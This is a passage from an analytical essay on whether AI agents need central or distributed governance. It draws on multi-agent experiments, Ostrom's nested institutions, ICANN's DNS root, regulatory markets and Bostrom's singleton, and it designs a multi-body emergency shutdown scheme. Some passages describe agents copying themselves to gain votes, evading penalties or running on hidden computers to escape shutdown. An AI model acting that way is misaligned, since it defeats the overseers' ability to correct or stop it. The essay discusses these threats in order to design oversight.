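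POLIS also includes a test in which four agents simultaneously request shares of 100 units of computing capacity. If the requests exceed the total, a program scales them all down. Agents running on GPT-4.1 Mini achieved 99.7% of the possible value when instructed to serve only their own principals, but 82.5% when instructed to maximise everyone's welfare. In the second case, several agents at once had each requested enough for the whole group. Abdullah X noticed this only after the main analysis, so it needs a proper test. Under the same welfare-maximising instructions, charging more for capacity when demand was high raised the figure to 97%. If the finding holds up, agents that aim to benefit everyone still need a rule to coordinate their requests.

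### Do teams work better with a coordinator?

Unlike the agents in these games, which have separate interests, agents in a team share a task and have to divide it well. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Each arrangement had the same tools and a similar computing budget. In one kind of team, a coordinator divides the work and combines the results. In another, the agents discuss the problem as peers and try to reach a consensus.

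| Task | Single agent's score | Change with a coordinator | Change with peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The structure of the task mattered far more than whether the team had a coordinator. In financial analysis, separate agents can study news, company filings and operations at the same time. In the Minecraft task, each step depends on the last. A single agent looks up the recipe for a wall, moves the stone into place and makes the wall. A coordinator might assign one agent to find the recipe, another to check the supplies and a third to do the work, and the team then uses its budget on messages.

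Kim and colleagues also report that teams of isolated agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures. The teams' task failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of single agents. Adding agents tended to make results worse when a single agent already had a success rate above about 45% on a task. If that pattern holds for stronger models, fewer jobs will need a team.

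A study of programming teams more strongly supports central assignment. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five agents a project with 20 parts. Some teams received a fixed division of labour and others had to organise themselves. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2.

No division of labour can speed up work that has to happen in sequence. If a share *p* of a project can run in parallel, then *s* agents can finish it at most

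1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast as one. Five agents could finish a project that is 90% parallel up to 3.6 times as fast, but one that is 20% parallel only 1.2 times as fast. Real teams usually fell short of this limit. Those with assigned tasks worked at a median of 1.36 times the speed of a single agent. Self-organised teams managed 0.88, so a typical one was slower than an agent working alone. Their agents overwrote each other's files, started on parts before the earlier parts were ready, and spent whole rounds exchanging messages. The median number of failed tests was 19 for self-organised teams and 4 for the others.

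Self-organised teams did have one advantage, which was that a faster agent could pick up a slow agent's unfinished work. In these teams, the slowest agent kept the others waiting for a median of 1.4 seconds per round, compared with 2.6 seconds in teams with fixed tasks.

However, no AI leader took part. The researchers assigned the tasks, and because they had designed the projects, they already knew which parts depended on which. Hayek's objection to central planning is that a planner usually lacks this kind of knowledge. The study is good evidence that a clear division of labour helps when someone already knows how to divide the work, but it didn't test how well an AI coordinator could work that out.

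Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested 15 arrangements of the same five agents, from fully central to fully decentralised. In five of six settings, some mixture achieved higher average accuracy than both pure forms, which is about what chance would produce. Thirteen of the 15 arrangements were mixtures, so if all 15 were equally good and only luck separated them, a mixture would come first 87% of the time. Combining the two approaches might still be best, but this result alone is not a reason to prefer it.

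### The experimenter as hidden sovereign

Every one of these experiments started with an honest authority in place. Rehm's laws ran automatically, so no agent could disobey one, and the checking program rejected any law whose catch limit would have starved a member. The program that fined colluding firms had access to every production figure and couldn't be bribed. The experimenters also fixed the membership, so no agent could copy itself to gain votes or return under a new name after a penalty. These experiments show what rules do when someone enforces them faithfully. They don't show how agents or their owners would get a faithful enforcer, which is the harder problem for both sides of the debate.

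None of the experiments compared several overlapping authorities with a single one either. Rehm's voters belonged to one legislature, and the governance graph had one controller. A sovereign could also run a legislature or fine a cartel, so results that favour self-rule or enforcement do not necessarily support polycentric governance, although they are often taken to.

The groups were small, with two to seven agents. Five agents form 10 pairs, whereas the roughly 1,200 that coordinated in the Hugging Face incident could have formed more than 700,000. In most groups, the agents all ran on the same model and had no real owners. Many of the models are a year or more out of date, and it is hard to predict which way newer ones would shift the results, because GPT-4o and GPT-5 behaved so differently as kings.

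Small changes in wording can matter as much as the institution. In Rehm's fatal lake simulation, agents approved their own removal 91% of the time after reading a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time after reading one about self-interest. Survival rates from a simulation are therefore a poor guide to how agents will fare when their owners write the instructions. Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable because the wording stays the same.

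The results on coordinators are the easiest to apply, since companies already run teams of agents that share a goal, but they provide little evidence about whether the world's agents need a single ruler. A coding team agrees on what counts as success, and its owner can count the failed tests and replace a bad coordinator. People disagree about what a world ruler should aim for, and they could not replace one that had the power to stop them.

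## How can central and local authority be combined?

A company risks little by letting a coordinator divide up its coding team's work, because it can replace the coordinator. Larger systems can also limit the risk of central authority by giving a central body only a few tasks, leaving the rest to others, and keeping some way to correct or replace whoever runs it. The hard part is choosing who makes the final decision about which tasks belong to the central body.

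### Nested government and subsidiarity

Elinor Ostrom's eighth design principle was that larger systems need layered institutions, which *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* calls "multiple layers of nested enterprises". Each layer has its own powers. For example, farmers on a side canal can fine a neighbour without asking the body that runs the main canal, but they can't take more water from the main canal than that body allows.

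Nesting provides a second chance to catch mistakes, according to *Nested governance*, an entry in SESMAD, a database on environmental management. If a village guard and a regional inspector each independently catch half of all illegal logging, together they catch three-quarters. Higher layers can also do what villagers can't. In the Bolivian municipality of San Rafael, for example, illegal loggers sometimes exchanged gunfire over valuable timber. Andersson and Ostrom (2007) argue in *An Analytical Agenda for the Study of Decentralized Resource Regimes* that national agencies and other outside bodies often have critical roles even where users govern themselves.

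The principle of subsidiarity assigns each task to the lowest layer that can do it well enough. The European Union's treaties apply it wherever the Union doesn't have exclusive power. In those areas, the Union may act only if the member states can't achieve the aim well enough themselves and the Union could do so better.

National parliaments can object that a proposal fails that test, but the EU's own Court of Justice makes the final decision. In the principle's first three decades, the court never struck down a law for breaking it. Lawmakers may have been careful to respect the principle, but a court that is part of the central authority may also be reluctant to limit that authority's power.

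### One root for the internet's names

The internet consists of many independent networks that share one system of names. When someone visits example.com, a program called a resolver finds the site's numerical address. If it has no stored answer, it gets the location of the .com servers from a root server, then the location of the servers for example.com from a .com server, and finally the address from a server for example.com. Each layer controls only the names directly below it.

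The top layer has to be unique. The Internet Architecture Board's *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2000) warns that if there were several public roots, people who clicked the same link could end up at different sites. Resolvers have no way to choose between conflicting answers, so they accept the first one they get. Two authorities could share a domain if, for example, one assigned names with an odd number of letters and the other assigned names with an even number. But they would first have to agree on that rule, so there would still be a single set of names.

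Twelve organisations run the internet's root servers. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit, coordinates what goes into the root. Its *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) confine it to matters that "require or significantly benefit from global coordination", which is close to subsidiarity. ICANN may not regulate the content of websites, and serving government officials can't be directors.

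The US government used to act as an outside check on ICANN through a contract it could decline to renew. When that contract ended in 2016, the Empowered Community took over the role, as BTW Media's *The empowered community that is not a member* explains. Its five members represent address registries, country domains, generic domains such as .com, internet users and governments. The community can reject budgets, remove the board and sue ICANN in court. The board therefore has final authority over ordinary business but not over its own powers.

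In May 2026, ICANN's board approved a bylaw change that allowed three reviews of the organization's performance to remain suspended. ALAC, the committee for internet users, objected. In its *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026), it calculated that the change could leave nine years between reports on ICANN's accountability. The petition needed support from one other member within seven days. None came, so the change stood (Wheeler, 2026, *Expiration of Rejection Action Petition Support Period*).

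The other members may simply have disagreed. In a similar dispute in 2025, one group argued that the community should first rethink which reviews it needed, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN to review reviews after review review request fails*. Still, an outside check is useful only if its holders are willing to use it.

Network operators also have some power, because each chooses which root servers its resolvers use. An operator that switched to different root servers on its own would risk cutting its customers off from names that everyone else could reach, so a threat to switch is serious only if many operators would do it together. This arrangement also makes a malicious root server hard to remove, because each resolver keeps its own list of root addresses. The lists don't expire, and some are years out of date.

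### A security standard that few adopted

The domain name system has a single root, but security still varies across it. The DNSSEC extensions let resolvers check cryptographic signatures so that an attacker can't send visitors to a false address. They protect a lookup only if the domain's owner has set up signing and the visitor's resolver checks the signature. After 20 years, the rates were 7% for signing and 36% for checking, according to APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026). If all domains were equally popular and the two rates were unrelated, about 2.5% of lookups would be protected.

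These numbers also help explain the delay. An owner who signs a domain protects only about a third of its visitors, and a provider that starts checking signatures protects its customers on only one in 14 domains. Mistakes can make a site unreachable. APNIC (2025) found some providers turning the checks off while others turned them on.

APNIC's *Measuring the use of DNSSEC* (2023) reports that about 60% of the Netherlands' .nl domains had DNSSEC by early 2023, apparently because of financial and other incentives. At that time, owners had signed about 7 million .com domains, or roughly one in 20.

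ICANN has slowed adoption too. Several country registries, including those of Switzerland and Sweden, have automated much of the work. But registries for generic domains need ICANN's approval to do so, and they still lacked it in February 2026. These registries matter because .com alone has 42% of the world's domains. So ICANN can delay a security improvement, but it has no general power to make the world's networks adopt one.

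### Governments set the goal, regulators compete

ICANN coordinates a technical system. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a different division of labour for AI. They think governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules and keep them current, while the industry bodies that have this knowledge don't answer to voters. Their scheme has four steps:

1. A government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
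2. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve it.
3. Every company in the field must buy the services of one licensed regulator, but can switch to another.
4. The government audits the regulators and can suspend or revoke their licences.

The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, since all must meet the same safety standard. They could also work across borders. A company that sells facial recognition in three countries could choose one regulator licensed in all three, though the targets might differ by country. Each government would keep final authority over its own market, subject to its courts and voters.

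One objection is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this risk and say governments must measure results and credibly threaten to revoke regulators' licences. A government might have to supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and honest regulators would have a reason to report rivals that cheated.

Suppose leniency earns a private regulator an extra $4 million a year, and its licence is worth $20 million in future profits. Leniency then pays unless the government has at least a 20% chance each year of detecting it and revoking the licence. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that governments have failed at this kind of oversight before. Credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and America's aviation regulator had far too little money to supervise Boeing properly before two of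 its 737 MAX aircraft crashed.

Measuring results is also much easier when failures are common. A government can compare accident rates across thousands of cars. But suppose lax testing raises the yearly chance that someone uses an AI model to make a biological weapon from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. A government that counted only attacks would probably see none for decades. For this case, Hadfield and Clark would have a government expert group judge the testing methods instead. The government would then need much of the expertise it lacks, and that lack was one reason for the scheme.

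They also admit that competition may fail if only two or three companies make a particular kind of AI. The scheme therefore looks better suited to the thousands of firms that use agents than to the few that train the most powerful models. (Clark works at Anthropic, which is one of those few.)

According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five approved verifiers, a similar Californian bill has failed, and a bill in the US House would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. The essay objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. It proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, so that insurers would lose money if they misjudged the risk. But an insurer with $10 billion can't lose more than that, even if a catastrophe costs $1 trillion.

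### A ruler that only guards the background

The most limited version of Bostrom's singleton is a superintelligent machine that acts as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions". It might stop anyone from building a weapon that could end civilisation, but otherwise leave laws, markets and courts alone. It would still have final authority over security, because by definition nobody can overrule a singleton.

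Bostrom warns against assuming that such a machine would share the habits of large human bureaucracies, such as expanding their powers. A machine needn't want the bigger budgets and additional staff that officials may want.

The machine's work could still grow even if it didn't seek more power. If a weapon requires a rare metal, the machine can watch the mines. But if a later discovery lets people make the weapon with ordinary laboratory equipment, the machine has to watch every laboratory, and perhaps every home, to follow the same rule. It would also have to judge whether each new technology was a threat, and no court could reverse its decision.

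To defeat any challenger, the machine would have to be stronger than all of them combined, even if its task were limited and it rarely acted. If people couldn't change its instructions, nobody could correct a mistake in them, but if only a few people could change them, those few would have final authority. A council of many countries could control the machine instead. Its members would have to agree before changing anything, and it would answer to courts. The system would then be polycentric by the test of final authority, but only if the machine reliably obeyed the council, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

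The choice between a centre and many authorities may look different for each task, so it helps to take three of them separately.

### Who should keep the register of agents?

A central register makes it harder for a banned owner to return under another name. Suppose 20 registers accept one another's agents, and each independently recognises a banned owner 90% of the time. A banned owner who tries all 20 has an 88% chance of getting into at least one. Separate registers might also give two agents the same name, and a payment meant for one could then go to the other.

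But whoever ran the only register could exclude an owner from trade, by mistake or to silence a critic. With 20 independent registers, an honest owner rejected by one could go to another, but so could a dishonest owner. A shared list of banned owners would prevent dishonest owners from doing this, but it would also spread every mistake to all 20 registers.

One compromise would follow the model of the domain name system. A central body could set the rule that keeps names unique, and many registers could check owners and issue identities. The central body could not regulate agents' behavior, just as ICANN may not regulate websites. Registers could share bans along with the evidence for them, and an owner could appeal to a court outside the registers. The court would then make the final decision on bans, which matter much more to an owner than names do.

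### Who should write the rules of trade?

Central authority is least needed in everyday trade. A hospital that orders blood and a café that orders coffee need different terms for late delivery, and people in each trade know what those terms should be. If one marketplace sets bad terms, others can avoid its mistake.

Common formats are worth having, though, because they reduce the number of translations agents need. If 20 marketplaces each describe orders differently, their agents need 190 translations, one for each pair. With a shared format, they need 20, one for each marketplace. The format can specify whether "03-07-2026" means 3 July or 7 March without setting delivery deadlines. A voluntary standards body could probably get firms to adopt a format, because any two firms that use it benefit at once, even if nobody else does. A safety measure that works only after most others have adopted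 it is more like DNSSEC, the security extension to the internet's domain name system, and may need rewards or a legal requirement.

Marketplaces shouldn't make the final decision when agents harm outsiders. For example, if suppliers' agents fix prices, the marketplace may gain from higher commissions, so a competition authority or court should decide. A national body could handle most goods, and an international one would be needed only if the agents and their customers were in different countries.

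### Who should hold the off switch?

The best reason for central authority is emergency shutdown, because a dangerous agent could copy itself while several authorities were still discussing what to do. But a false alarm could stop agents that hospitals and payment systems depend on, and someone who controlled the shutdown system could threaten to use it.

Requiring several bodies to agree can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose each body recognises 90% of emergencies and mistakes 5% of false alarms for emergencies, independently of the others.

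| Who must order the shutdown | Real emergencies stopped | False alarms that cause a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| A single body | 90% | 5% |
| Any one of five | 99.999% | 23% |
| Any two of five | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| Any three of five | 99.1% | 0.1% |
| All five | 59% | Less than 1 in 3 million |

Requiring three of five bodies to agree on a pause makes both missed emergencies and false alarms less likely than leaving the decision to one body. But if all five relied on the same AI model to detect emergencies, they could all miss the same emergency or act on the same false alarm. Agreement also takes time. One solution is to let any of the five order a one-hour pause and require three to extend it. Most false alarms would then cause a pause of only an hour. A limit on how often each body could act alone would stop it from ordering one pause after another.

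The power to shut agents down should also be easy to take away. Unlike the lists of root servers, the cryptographic keys that authorise a shutdown could expire every few months unless the other bodies renewed them.

None of this would stop an agent running on hidden computers in a country that ignored the order. A singleton might be able to stop it, which is the main argument for having one. Without a singleton, governments could require the companies that rent out computing power to obey the five bodies, and could press other countries to do the same. This would cover much, but not all, of the computing power that a large group of agents needs.

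### Will the centre grow too strong or prove too weak?

People who distrust central power expect it to grow. If a central body asks for one new power in each of ten crises, and the others refuse it 80% of the time, it still has an 89% chance of gaining at least one. ICANN has faced pressure to expand its powers. DNF Newsbot reported that ICANN was considering a bylaw change to let it enforce contract clauses about the content of websites. The Empowered Community would have had to consent to the change. The bylaws forbid ICANN to compete with the registries it coordinates, but in an emergency, which they don't define, they let it take "whatever steps are necessary" to protect the internet's stability.

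People who want a strong centre worry that one with narrow powers will fail when it is most needed. The American Congress, for example, couldn't pay its army under the Articles of Confederation. In a fast-moving crisis, even a few hours spent asking for permission could be too long.

Both worries are reasonable, but they concern different decisions. The centre may need to act immediately in an emergency, but it rarely needs a permanent new power that quickly. It could therefore act without permission for a short time, then lose any new power unless outsiders voted to let it keep that power.

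ICANN's rules show why it matters whether a change needs outsiders' approval or takes effect unless they block it. In June 2026, an ordinary bylaw change by the board stood because no second member of the Empowered Community supported the petition against it. Changes to certain fundamental bylaws need the Community's approval. ICANN's correspondence log records that four of the five members supported two such amendments that summer, while the governments abstained. If the first change had needed the same approval, it would have failed unless enough members supported it.

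Requiring approval makes useful changes harder too, and lets any holdout demand concessions. It would therefore be a poor rule for updating a message format, but a sensible one for extending a shutdown or adding to the list of banned weapons. The emergency powers need practice, because they may not work if nobody has tried them. Regular drills on a small group of agents would show whether three of the five bodies can reach a decision within the hour, and whether the companies that run the computers obey it.
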